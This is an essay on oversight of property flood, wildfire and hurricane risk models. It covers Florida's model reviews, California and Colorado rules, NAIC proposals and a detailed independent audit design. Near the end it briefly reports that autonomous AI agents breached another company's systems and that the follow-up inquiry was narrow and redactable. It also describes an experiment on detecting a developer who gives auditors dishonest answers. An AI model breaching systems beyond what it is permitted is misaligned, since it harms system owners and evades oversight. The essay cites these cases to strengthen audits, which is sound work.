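Some of the disclosure rules would answer complaints that homeowners have made about listing-site scores:

- A modeller that cites independent peer review must name the reviewers, give the dates, and describe any continuing relationship with them. The reviews have to concern the model's components "as currently functioning". First Street's published flood paper describes a simulation that the company has since replaced.
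- A modeller that changes its model must give the reason for each change and map its effect on expected losses, county by county. The owner whose First Street score rose from 1 to 8 in about a year got nothing comparable.
- Acceptance covers one version of a model. When Moody's wanted to run its accepted hurricane model on an updated software platform in 2025, it had to ask the commission first. The acting chair consulted two of the outside specialists before agreeing that the update was equivalent, according to a letter from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025).

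The 2025 standards also include the commission's first standard on artificial intelligence. A modeller must document its policy on AI and each use of AI in the model, including the training data, the training procedure and "measures of effectiveness". The standard sets no minimum level of accuracy and doesn't require a test on storms held back from training, so a reviewer would have to ask about data leakage. The commission hasn't applied the standard yet. Companies had until November 2026 to give notice that they wanted a review under the new standards, and the commission is due to vote between May and July 2027. Until then, insurers are relying on models that passed earlier versions of the standards. Six hurricane models had passed the 2023 version by November 2025.

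The process depends on qualified people. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 voting seats were vacant, including those reserved for experts in hurricane meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The commissioners could still get good advice from the visiting team, whose 11 specialists included several in those fields.

### Flood joins the list

In 2014 Florida's legislature extended the commission's work to flood insurance for homes, and the commission adopted its first flood standards in 2017. These added a seventh group of standards, on how water moves through rivers and over land. Dusseau and colleagues describe Florida's government as the only one in the United States that regulates flood catastrophe models.

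The commission accepted three flood models in November 2024, according to Insurance Journal. Two are private, one from Karen Clark & Company and one from Impact Forecasting, which is owned by the insurance broker Aon. The third is a public model that eight universities developed under Florida International University's direction, according to FIU News' *New FIU-led coastal and inland flood loss model certified by the state* (2024).

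The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report 2021 Flood Standards* (2024) shows how much time a review takes. Specialists spent five days on Impact Forecasting's model in June 2024 and another four in September. Impact Forecasting's representatives included a hydrologist from Fathom, which helped First Street build its original flood model. The review did not cover First Street's own model, which isn't on the commission's list of accepted models.

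### What "accurate" means in Florida

Under the statute, the commission must judge whether models are accurate or reliable, but the statute defines neither word. The commission defines a model as accurate if it meets the commission's standards, and as reliable if repeated use gives statistically similar results without inherent or known bias. It adds that accuracy can't necessarily mean that a model "conforms exactly to known facts", since that would contradict the nature of this kind of modelling.

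This is defensible, because nobody can check a 100-year loss against a few decades of claims. But it means the commission judges how a company built and tested its model, and two accepted models can give very different estimates. The flood models are an extreme case. Dusseau and colleagues included all three accepted models in their comparison, and Karen Clark & Company's burn rate for Florida was $0.17, while the other two were at least $1.81. Unless the pending correction changes those figures drastically, at least one of the three is badly wrong about the average insured home in Florida, even though all three meet the commission's definition of "accurate".

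Hurricane wind models have had many more years of review, and they still leave a wide range of possible losses. For a hurricane loss with a 100-year return period, Weinkle and Pielke's *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017) found a range of $33 billion to $192 billion across five models submitted to the commission. Dusseau and colleagues report these figures as the outer limits of the models' 95% confidence bands, so the range includes each model's own uncertainty. The five central estimates may be much closer together than the almost sixfold difference between those limits.

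Weinkle and Pielke argue that science can't settle which of many conflicting theories of hurricane risk is right, so modellers choose between them partly by preference, and their models come to include political positions about which risks society should manage. Heitfield's later work supports the first part of this argument. All seven hurricane models that Florida had approved in 2021 start from the same federal record of storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s, and their developers have much the same information about buildings. Heitfield therefore attributes the differences between the models mainly to the developers' assumptions and judgements. Some companies, for example, give less weight to old storms because they think the climate has changed. That is a scientific judgement, which later storms could support or undermine, so calling it political seems to go too far.

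The seven approved models' estimates differ enough to affect premiums. Heitfield sorted Florida's zip codes into four groups by risk. In the riskiest group, the lowest of the models' estimates were similar to the average estimates for the next-riskiest group. An insurer could move a neighbourhood down a category by choosing a different approved model.

### Choosing between approved models

Florida forbids insurers to alter an accepted model in a rate filing, but they can still choose which one to use. Heitfield calls the risk "cherry picking" and sets out how it would work. Suppose the regulator limits each premium to the expected loss plus a fair markup:

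**Maximum premium = expected loss × (1 + markup)**

Suppose three approved models estimate a home's expected annual loss at $1,000, $1,200 and $1,800, and the regulator allows a markup of 25%. If the regulator accepts whichever model the insurer submits, the insurer will submit the third and may charge up to $2,250. A new model that estimated $2,000 would raise that limit to $2,500. If the regulator relies on its own model, which estimates $1,200, the limit is $1,500 whatever the insurer submits, so the new model would not change it.

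This is a good argument for a public model. Florida has one for hurricanes, and its regulator uses it when reviewing rates. Heitfield thinks the regulator probably considers both the public model and the insurer's. That may be why premiums in Florida are higher where the approved models disagree more. Another possible explanation is that insurers charge extra wherever they are unsure of the risk. Heitfield's data can't show which is right.

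For flood insurance, the statute also allows an insurer to file the simple average of several models' results. Averaging limits cherry-picking only if the insurer can't choose which models to include. Averaging results as far apart as $0.17 and $1.81 would also produce a figure of about $1, which is far from both.

### California's wildfire models

California insurers have been able to use wildfire catastrophe models to justify their overall rates only since a rule change in December 2024, as Heitfield explains, and the state must review each model first.

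The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* lists notices for three models, from Verisk, Karen Clark & Company and Moody's. The department began accepting petitions for review in January 2025. Verisk's model was the first to complete review, in late July, and Karen Clark & Company's followed within days, according to Insurance Journal. The California Department of Insurance (2025) describes a six-month public process to vet the models' integrity. Verisk reports that consumer advocates took part in its model's review.

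The procedure determines what information an insurer must supply when it applies for rates based on a model. Once the review is complete, insurers can use the model in rate filings, but the review is not a finding that the model can predict which houses on a street will burn.

In return for being allowed to use models, insurers commit to writing more policies in high-risk areas, which the department calls an "only in California" requirement. This may help owners who can't find cover, but it doesn't improve a model's estimates.

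The main dispute has been over how much of a model the public may see. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, objected that the new rules would let companies withhold information that Proposition 103, the state's 1988 insurance law, makes public. Modellers everywhere tend to respond that a company has little reason to develop a better model if competitors can read the details. Florida's compromise gives the modeller some protection but lets outsiders see losses by zip code, so a model's code can stay confidential without its results being kept secret.

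California has also moved to create a public wildfire model, NBC Bay Area reported in 2025. Like insurers in Florida, those in California can choose which model to use in rate filings, with three private ones available. The regulator could check the private models against a public one, but only if its developers had tested it at least as thoroughly.

These reviews cover catastrophe models. A separate 2022 California regulation covers the wildfire scores that insurers use to price coverage for individual homes. It requires the insurer to tell the owner the score, explain it, and allow an appeal.

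### Colorado's right to an answer

Colorado has gone further in a law that its governor signed on 28 May 2025, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Risk Model Use in Property Insurance Policies* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025) requires an insurer that uses a wildfire score to send each customer a written notice every year with the score and a plain-language explanation. The duty applies whether the insurer uses the score to set the price, decide whom to cover or refuse a renewal.

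Hall Evans' *New Wildfire and Catastrophe Risk Model Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadlines:

| Event | What the insurer must do |
|---|---|
| Someone applies for a policy | Provide the score within 15 days |
| A policy comes up for renewal | Include the score in the renewal offer or the notice of non-renewal |
| An owner has completed protective work and asks for a new score | Provide it within 30 days |
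| An owner appeals | Acknowledge the appeal within 10 days and decide it within 30 |

Under these rules, Mike Gregory, the Californian whose insurer dropped him in 2018, would have found his FireLine score in his non-renewal notice instead of learning it only later. The 30-day deadline also differs sharply from First Street's policy on disputes.

The owner appeals to the insurer, which usually bought the score from someone else. An appeal should work for a factual mistake. If the record shows a wooden roof and the owner has a photograph of a tile one, the insurer can correct the record and ask for a new score. An appeal works less well if the model itself is wrong, for example because it exaggerates the danger of a gentle slope. The insurer may not know how the model treats slopes, and the owner has no data on how similar houses have fared. An insurer that rejects an appeal must explain its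 reasons to the state's insurance division only if the division asks.

Some scores, including Cotality's main wildfire score, leave out protective work altogether, so they don't change when an owner clears brush or replaces vents. Colorado addresses this weakness by requiring insurers to offer discounts to certain customers whose protective work the model leaves out (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2025), so premiums can fall even if scores stay the same.

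Insurers must also share information about their models with the state's insurance commissioner. Legislative staff expected the regulator's work, including writing detailed rules and reviewing filings, to begin in fiscal year 2026–27, so it is too early to judge how many appeals succeed. The staff also expected the extra workload to be minimal, which suggests that nobody was planning reviews on the scale of Florida's.

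### Regulating the companies that sell the scores

State regulators have authority over insurers but often little direct authority over the companies that sell insurers their data. A paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) describes a regulator that couldn't get the information it needed about one outside company and drafted a bulletin telling insurers to stop using that company. The information arrived soon afterwards, and the regulator dropped the bulletin. But a regulator can't credibly threaten to ban a product that most of the state's insurers depend on.

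The NAIC drafts rules that individual states can then adopt. In its 2023 model bulletin on AI, it asks insurers to keep a written programme for managing the AI they use, including systems bought from others. A newer proposal, the *12/9/25 Exposure Draft* (2025), would require sellers to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their models or data for work that directly affects consumers.

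Industry groups objected, and by March 2026 the working group was considering narrower rules about who must register, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). In July, the NAIC (2026) published a further draft for comment, specifically on pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes home insurance. It would give regulators a registry showing which insurers had bought which models, along with access to records of model changes and the results of any tests for unfair bias.

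Such a registry would let a regulator look up which company's estimates insurers follow, which economists now have to infer from premiums. It would help homeowners only indirectly, because the companies' submissions would be confidential. It would also record changes to the models without testing their accuracy, so a regulator could learn that a company had updated its vegetation data in March but not whether the new scores predict fires better than the old ones.

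Models also affect how much capital an insurer must hold. The law firm Mitchell Williams (2026) reports that the NAIC formally added wildfire to the catastrophe part of its capital formula in spring 2026. Heitfield notes that the NAIC recommends basing such capital charges on modelled losses. Regulators therefore have a second reason to care about models that understate wildfire losses, which could leave an insurer with too little money after a bad year as well as premiums that are too low.

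### What US bank regulators expect

Under guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, regulators expected American banks to test the models they relied on, including those they bought. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew older guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

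Under the new guidance, banks should match their checks to the size of the risk, but they are not required to. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, as saying "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank that never tests the flood scores it buys for its mortgages would therefore be going against the guidance without breaking any rule in it.

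The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The machine-learning models behind property scores, such as Z-FIRE, are generally not generative AI or AI agents, so the guidance would cover them if a bank relied on them.

A bank has commercial reasons to test a score, since it loses money if a borrower defaults on a ruined house. But it can sell many of its mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which weakens that incentive. Its internal tests are also meant to protect the bank rather than individual homeowners. Scores that are too high for one house and too low for another may do little harm to the bank's portfolio, and the owner of the first house would never hear about the test.

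### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, replaced its 2019 expectations on climate risk with a more detailed set in December 2025. It expects firms to understand the limits of the climate data and models they use, including those they buy. These expectations are closer to a duty than the new American guidance is, because British supervisors can press a firm that falls short. But they are a matter between the firm and its supervisor, and give a homeowner no way to see or challenge a score.

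The EU's AI Act imposes duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight for AI uses it lists as high-risk. These include assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Home insurance is not on the list, so an insurer doesn't take on these duties merely by pricing a house with a machine-learning wildfire model. A lender's system might be covered if a home's flood score affected the assessment of the borrower's creditworthiness, though probably not if the bank used the score only to value the house.

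### One house, reviewed and unreviewed

The main American rules differ most in what they examine and in what they offer the owner:

| Rule or product | What someone examines | Who examines it | What the public sees | Can the owner appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's model review | The whole hurricane or flood model | A state commission and outside specialists | The final submission and the votes, but not trade secrets | No, only the modeller can |
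| California's review of wildfire models | Models for use in rate filings | The insurance department, with public participation | Notices of completed reviews | Not against the model, but a separate rule covers scores used in pricing |
| Colorado's 2025 law | An individual home's score, if the owner appeals | The insurer | How to appeal and which discounts exist | Yes, to the insurer |
| NAIC draft, July 2026 | Sellers' records and bias tests | State regulators | Little, because submissions are confidential | It deals with sellers, not individual scores |
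| US bank guidance | Models the bank relies on | The bank | Nothing, unless the bank publishes it | No |
| Score on a listing site | Nothing that these rules require | Nobody, unless the provider arranges it | Whatever the provider publishes | First Street generally refuses |

Florida examines models most thoroughly but does nothing for an owner whose score is wrong. Colorado gives owners who appeal an answer but has no comparable check on the model. Owners need both, because an appeal can't correct a bad model, and a good model can still produce a wrong score from incorrect data about the roof.

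A review also covers less than a company's customers might assume. Florida has accepted hurricane models from Cotality and its predecessors since 1997, but a buyer can't judge Cotality's wildfire scores from that. California's review of Verisk's wildfire catastrophe model didn't cover FireLine, which is a separate product. Florida's requirement to use an accepted model applies to rate filings, but insurers also use models to decide which homes to cover, and that decision can matter more to an owner than the rate.

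Scrutiny differs most between the models used by insurers and those used by listing sites. A family buying a house in Florida may pay a hurricane premium based on a model that specialists have spent days examining. The flood score on that house's listing comes from a model the commission has never accepted, and First Street could replace that model at any time without telling the state. This difference has a legal basis, since the commission judges models for insurance rates and First Street doesn't need its approval to publish a score. It is harder to justify by the harm a wrong score can do, because a mistaken "extreme" flood label can cost a seller more than many owners pay for several years of insurance.

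Florida's attorney general, who is suing First Street over its scores, is also one of the three trustees of the state board that houses the commission. The state therefore already has people who know how to examine a flood model, but nobody has assigned them to examine the one behind the scores that home buyers see.

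## What would an adequate independent audit contain?

If Florida assigned its specialists to the flood scores on property listings, they would first have to write down the claim they were testing. First Street's flood score combines likelihood with depth, so they would test the probability behind it. The claim might read: "Each year, water reaches the building at about one in 100 homes rated at a 1% annual chance of flooding."

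The auditor would also state which use of the score the test is meant to support, because the same score could pass for one use and fail for another. In 2020 the American Flood Coalition, a nonprofit, advised that First Street's national data were useful for "risk awareness" but not for regulatory decisions, according to Condon's (2023) study in *Climate Services* of the companies that sell climate risk data.

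An audit also needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit of an AI system as a hypothesis test and compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a score is accurate, inconclusive evidence doesn't change that presumption. If the provider has to prove accuracy, it can't use the same evidence to advertise the score as accurate for individual properties. Requiring proof seems fairer when an insurer wants to drop a customer, while presuming accuracy seems fairer when a score only prompts a buyer to ask about drainage.

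### From addresses to published errors

Next, the auditor checks the recorded coordinates, building outline, floor height and any flood defences for a random sample of homes. Owners' complaints are too one-sided to replace this step. Errors can be as crude as placing a land-based asset in the ocean, which one of the seven providers that Steinberg assessed had done. If inspectors visit 600 homes and find serious mistakes in the records of 12, the true rate of such mistakes is probably between 1% and 3.5%.

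Before each flood season, the provider deposits its forecasts for every home in the country, so it can't tell which homes the auditor will use. The auditor publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single rating. This stops a provider with several ratings from choosing the most flattering one after a disaster. It also prevents data leakage, since a forecast archived in May can't have used data from a flood in September.

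After the season, the auditor compares the forecasts with insurance claims and other records of which homes flooded. Public federal claims records are anonymised, so the auditor needs a confidential version with addresses. For a quicker answer, the auditor could use old claims from a private insurer, but only if the provider had never seen them.

The auditor then repeats the comparison separately by region, building type and income group, since a good national average can hide bad results for mobile homes or mountain towns.

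An audit result may no longer apply after the provider updates its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most capable general-purpose AI systems, recommends that a certificate lapse automatically when its underlying assumptions no longer hold. For home scores, the auditor could run the old and new versions on the same sample. The earlier result would still be a fair guide if 1% of homes changed category, but not if 30% did. A provider that overhauls its model every year would never complete a five-year test of one version. The auditor could keep testing the archived forecasts, but the results would measure the company's track record, not the accuracy of the scores now on sale.

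Finally, the auditor publishes the results, including the failures and margins of error. The provider can correct factual mistakes in the draft but can't remove findings. A recent AI investigation shows why these terms matter. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only outside investigation lasted six days and covered seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. On similar terms, a score provider could keep the regions where its scores are least accurate out of the audit.

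### A flood audit in numbers

Suppose the auditor picks 400 watersheds across the country and 75 homes in each: 25 that the provider rates at a 0.2% annual chance of flooding, 25 at 1% and 25 at 5%. The sample would have 30,000 homes, 10,000 at each rating, so five years of observation would give 50,000 house-years per rating.

Insurance claims alone would miss many shallow floods, so the auditor also asks every owner once a year whether water reached the building. Inspectors visit some of the homes after storms to estimate how many floods were missed by both the claims and the owners' reports.

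Because neighbouring homes flood together, assume a correlation of 0.2 between homes with the same rating in the same watershed. Assume also that storms striking several watersheds at once remove three-quarters of the remaining information. For each rating, that leaves:

**50,000 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.2) ÷ 4 ≈ 2,150 independent house-years**

To pass on calibration, the number of floods must be between two-thirds of the forecast and one and a half times the forecast.

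| Forecast annual chance | Floods expected | Passing range | Chance of failing a correct forecast | Chance of catching a true rate twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 67 to 150 | More than a third | About three-quarters |
| 1% | 500 | 333 to 750 | About 7% | About 95% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,667 to 3,750 | Under 1% | Almost certain |

The test works well for the two higher ratings. It would fail too many correct forecasts for the lowest rating, so the auditor should publish that rating's count without a verdict. A fair test of the lowest rating would need about five times as many watersheds, or 25 years.

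To test ranking, the auditor calculates the area under the curve (AUC) within each watershed, so the provider gets no credit for telling dangerous regions from safe ones. A provider that gave every home its watershed's average chance could be perfectly calibrated but would have an AUC of 0.5. If all three forecasts are right, the AUC will be about 0.76, give or take about 0.025 by chance. A reasonable requirement is that the score reach an AUC of 0.70 and beat a simple free measure, such as height above the nearest stream.

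Separate results for smaller groups are less certain. Suppose the poorest fifth of the homes are concentrated in a fifth of the watersheds. The auditor could test these homes' 5% ratings about as reliably as the whole sample's 1% ratings, but a test of their 1% ratings would be as unreliable as a test of the whole sample's 0.2% ratings. If the auditor tests ten groups, each with a 7% chance of failing even though its ratings are accurate, there is about an even chance that at least one will fail this way. The auditor should name the groups in advance and check any failure against another season's floods before treating it as proven.

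A provider could pass this audit and still be wrong about any particular house. Its forecasts could also be 30% too low for every house, which would matter to an insurer setting premiums. The audit wouldn't test repair costs or the rise in risk that a provider builds into a 30-year forecast.

Cost is the obvious objection. If an inspection costs $500 and each yearly questionnaire $10, the 600 visits and five years of questionnaires would cost $1.8 million, excluding salaries, visits after storms and data work. These unit costs are guesses, but the total is not unreasonable for this industry. Condon found First Street advertising a property portfolio analysis service at $200,000 a year, so $1.8 million would buy nine annual subscriptions. The auditor could also use the record of which homes flooded to test every other provider, as long as each had archived its forecasts and the sample included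 enough homes at each of its ratings.

### What each level of access can reveal

An auditor could carry out most of this design without seeing the model. Deeper access mainly helps the auditor explain a failure or find one before a flood reveals it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying scores | Compare archived forecasts with later floods | Wrong probabilities, poor ranking, errors concentrated in one group | The cause of the errors |
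| Querying the model | Change one detail of a house and ask again | Ignored floor heights, implausible jumps between neighbouring points | Whether the model learned from the test events |
| Reading documents and input data | Trace the facts behind a score | Guessed building details, old levee records, unpublished test failures | Mistakes in the code |
| Inspecting code and training data | Rebuild the model without a particular flood or fire | Programming errors, data leakage, undocumented changes | Whether the future will match the model's assumptions |

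Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to query the model. Querying doesn't expose the provider's method, and auditors can repeat the same queries after the model is updated. They can also test invented cases, such as the same house with its floor three feet higher. But Cen and Alur acknowledge that querying can't show whether the developer followed good practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for also giving auditors access to a system's inner workings and to its documentation, code and data. It also concludes that auditors should state what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise.

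In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, software auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Making more queries usually helped much more than seeing the model's inner layers, because the gap can be calculated from the predictions alone. An auditor comparing income groups should therefore ask for scores for more homes before asking for code. The auditor also needs records of actual floods, because a gap in average scores between rich and poor areas may reflect a real difference in danger.

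Access mattered far more for detecting dishonest answers. In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A detector given only the final predictions did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. Adding the raw number behind each prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding the inner layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

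These were small artificial models with five inputs. A flood simulation has no such layers, although river flows and water levels might serve a similar purpose. An auditor of home scores also has a simpler way to detect a provider that prepares special answers, which is to have someone buy the same scores as an ordinary customer and compare them with the ones the provider supplied.

### Open models as benchmarks

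An open model gives the auditor a benchmark that anyone can inspect. For wildfire, CarbonPlan's Open Climate Risk is the obvious candidate. Chegwidden and colleagues released its data and code under a licence they can't revoke, so a provider whose scores performed worse than the benchmark couldn't have it withdrawn.

Open Climate Risk treats every building as generic, so a company that charges for details of roofs and vents should rank neighbouring houses more accurately when a fire reaches them. If it doesn't, the extra data aren't adding much.

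The auditor shouldn't penalise a provider merely for disagreeing with the open model, but can use disagreement between models to decide where to sample more homes. For example, Open Climate Risk gives notably higher risks than an earlier public dataset on the eastern slopes of the Cascades, in the foothills of southern California and in the Texas panhandle, so the choice of model matters more in those places.

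### Protecting trade secrets and claimants

The audit needs the provider's model and insurance claims records, both of which are confidential. The provider doesn't want competitors to see its model, and claimants don't want strangers to know that their homes flooded. Brundage and colleagues describe how companies planning a merger handle a similar problem. They use "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members can see the information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

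For a flood audit, the provider would put its archived forecasts in a secure data room, and the insurer would add its claims. The auditor's software would match them by address and release only totals. It might withhold any result based on fewer than 20 homes, since a table showing one flooded house in a small valley could identify the owner. The provider would never learn which homes had claims, which protects the owners and stops the provider from tuning its model to the sample.

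Inspecting code takes more trust. The auditor could work at the provider's office on a computer that can't send files out, much as Florida's visiting specialists do when they view trade secrets. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report one such trial, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

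These safeguards weaken the argument that trade secrets make independent testing impossible. But outside scientists still couldn't examine the model themselves, so a data room would only partly answer Condon's objection that proprietary methods escape peer review.

### What buyers could see

A listing could show a range, such as "30%, plausibly between 10% and 60%", instead of a single number. Many providers could already supply one. Steinberg found that about half of the seven providers calculate low, middle and high estimates, but that some quote financial losses to four decimal places, which is more precision than their methods can justify.

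A range, such as 10% to 60%, represents uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, but a seller may quote the 10% and a nervous buyer may fix on the 60%. The range also covers only the uncertainties that the provider included. The climate scenario should appear beside it. Condon describes a town meeting in Voss, Norway, where residents watched an animation of an unprecedented flood based on a high-emissions future. Some saw it as a "shock tactic" that hid the uncertainty.

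Showing several providers' estimates side by side would reveal disagreements that one provider's range may miss. The estimates would have to measure the same thing, such as the chance of water reaching the building within 30 years. The site would also have to choose the providers, or sellers would display the lowest estimate. To avoid clutter, the site could show a second estimate only where it differs substantially from the first.

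Labels for low-confidence areas are probably the easiest improvement. A site could add one wherever the model has failed an audit or the provider has guessed an important fact about the building. The site has to follow a published rule for adding labels, or sellers whose homes have high risk scores will lobby for them. Some buyers may also read "low confidence" as "low risk", so "The risk could be much higher or lower than shown" would be clearer.

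Redfin's experiment compared a score with no score, so it doesn't show how buyers would respond to any of these formats. A listing site could test them in the same way before choosing one.

### Correction rights, and pressure to lower scores

Credit reports offer a model for correcting mistakes. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person can dispute an error for free. The credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. Someone who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file.

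The law gives people a right to accurate facts, not to a better credit score. A similar rule for homes would require a provider to correct a wrong address or floor height, recalculate the score, and send the new score to every site that displays it. It wouldn't require the provider to change its rainfall model just because an owner disliked the result. The rule about deleting unverified facts would need to change, because a flood damage model needs a floor height. The provider could instead mark an unverified height as an estimate.

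The comparison is weakest for buyers. Owners will mostly challenge scores that are too high, so corrections will tend to lower scores. Official flood maps may already have this problem. Condon cites reports that FEMA grants 89% of the roughly 30,000 map appeals it hears each year, including some for properties that have flooded before. The high rate doesn't prove that FEMA is too lenient, since owners may appeal only when they have good evidence. But evidence can be expensive. New York City paid a consultant millions of dollars to help challenge its map, an expense few towns could afford.

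Public pressure can also force a map's withdrawal before anyone tests it. In June 2022, Oregon published a wildfire risk map covering every tax lot in the state. Owners wanted to know why neighbouring houses had different ratings and why protective work hadn't lowered theirs. Thousands of people tried to contact officials, hundreds appealed, and the state withdrew the map after five weeks. Many people blamed the map for their insurers' decisions, although every insurer told the state it wasn't using it.

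A provider can resist this pressure by publishing a list of the evidence it accepts and checking the neighbours' records whenever it corrects a map error. The auditor can then treat corrected homes as a separate group. If homes whose estimated annual flood risk had been lowered from 5% to 1% kept flooding at 4% a year, the corrections would be too generous.

### Who should pay and choose the auditor?

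Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. Condon's comparison with credit rating agencies shows the danger of letting a company hire its own auditor. Securities issuers paid the agencies for ratings and could shop around for a favourable one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies misrepresented the risk of complex mortgage securities. A score provider that chose its own auditor could shop around in the same way.

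Brundage and colleagues would forbid any payment that depends on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still soften its findings to win the next contract. Their alternatives include payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate risk estimates, but an insurer paying for an audit of home scores might care mainly about underestimates, which cost it money. Funding the audit through a levy on score sales, with a regulator assigning the auditor, looks better. The levy would also spread the cost of recording which homes flooded across all the providers whose scores could be tested against that record.

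Finding auditors without conflicts of interest would still be hard, because many people who understand flood models build or sell them. Brundage and colleagues would bar people with a direct financial stake from leading an audit, but allow them a narrower technical role if they disclose the stake. Under that rule, the two Los Angeles flood researchers who have a stake in another flood-risk company could advise on the city's drains but not decide whether First Street passed.

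Condon proposes a National Climate Service that would offer public risk information alongside private products and advise regulators on the science. It could also hold the archived forecasts and maintain open benchmarks. But in 2011 Congress refused a request to set one up, so state insurance regulators are a more realistic place to start.

Official approval also carries risks. Condon warns that once agencies rely on a private company's ratings, the arrangement becomes hard to undo. Lenders might also treat approval of a score for warning home buyers as permission to use it to refuse mortgages. The certificate should therefore state the model version, the approved use and an expiry date.
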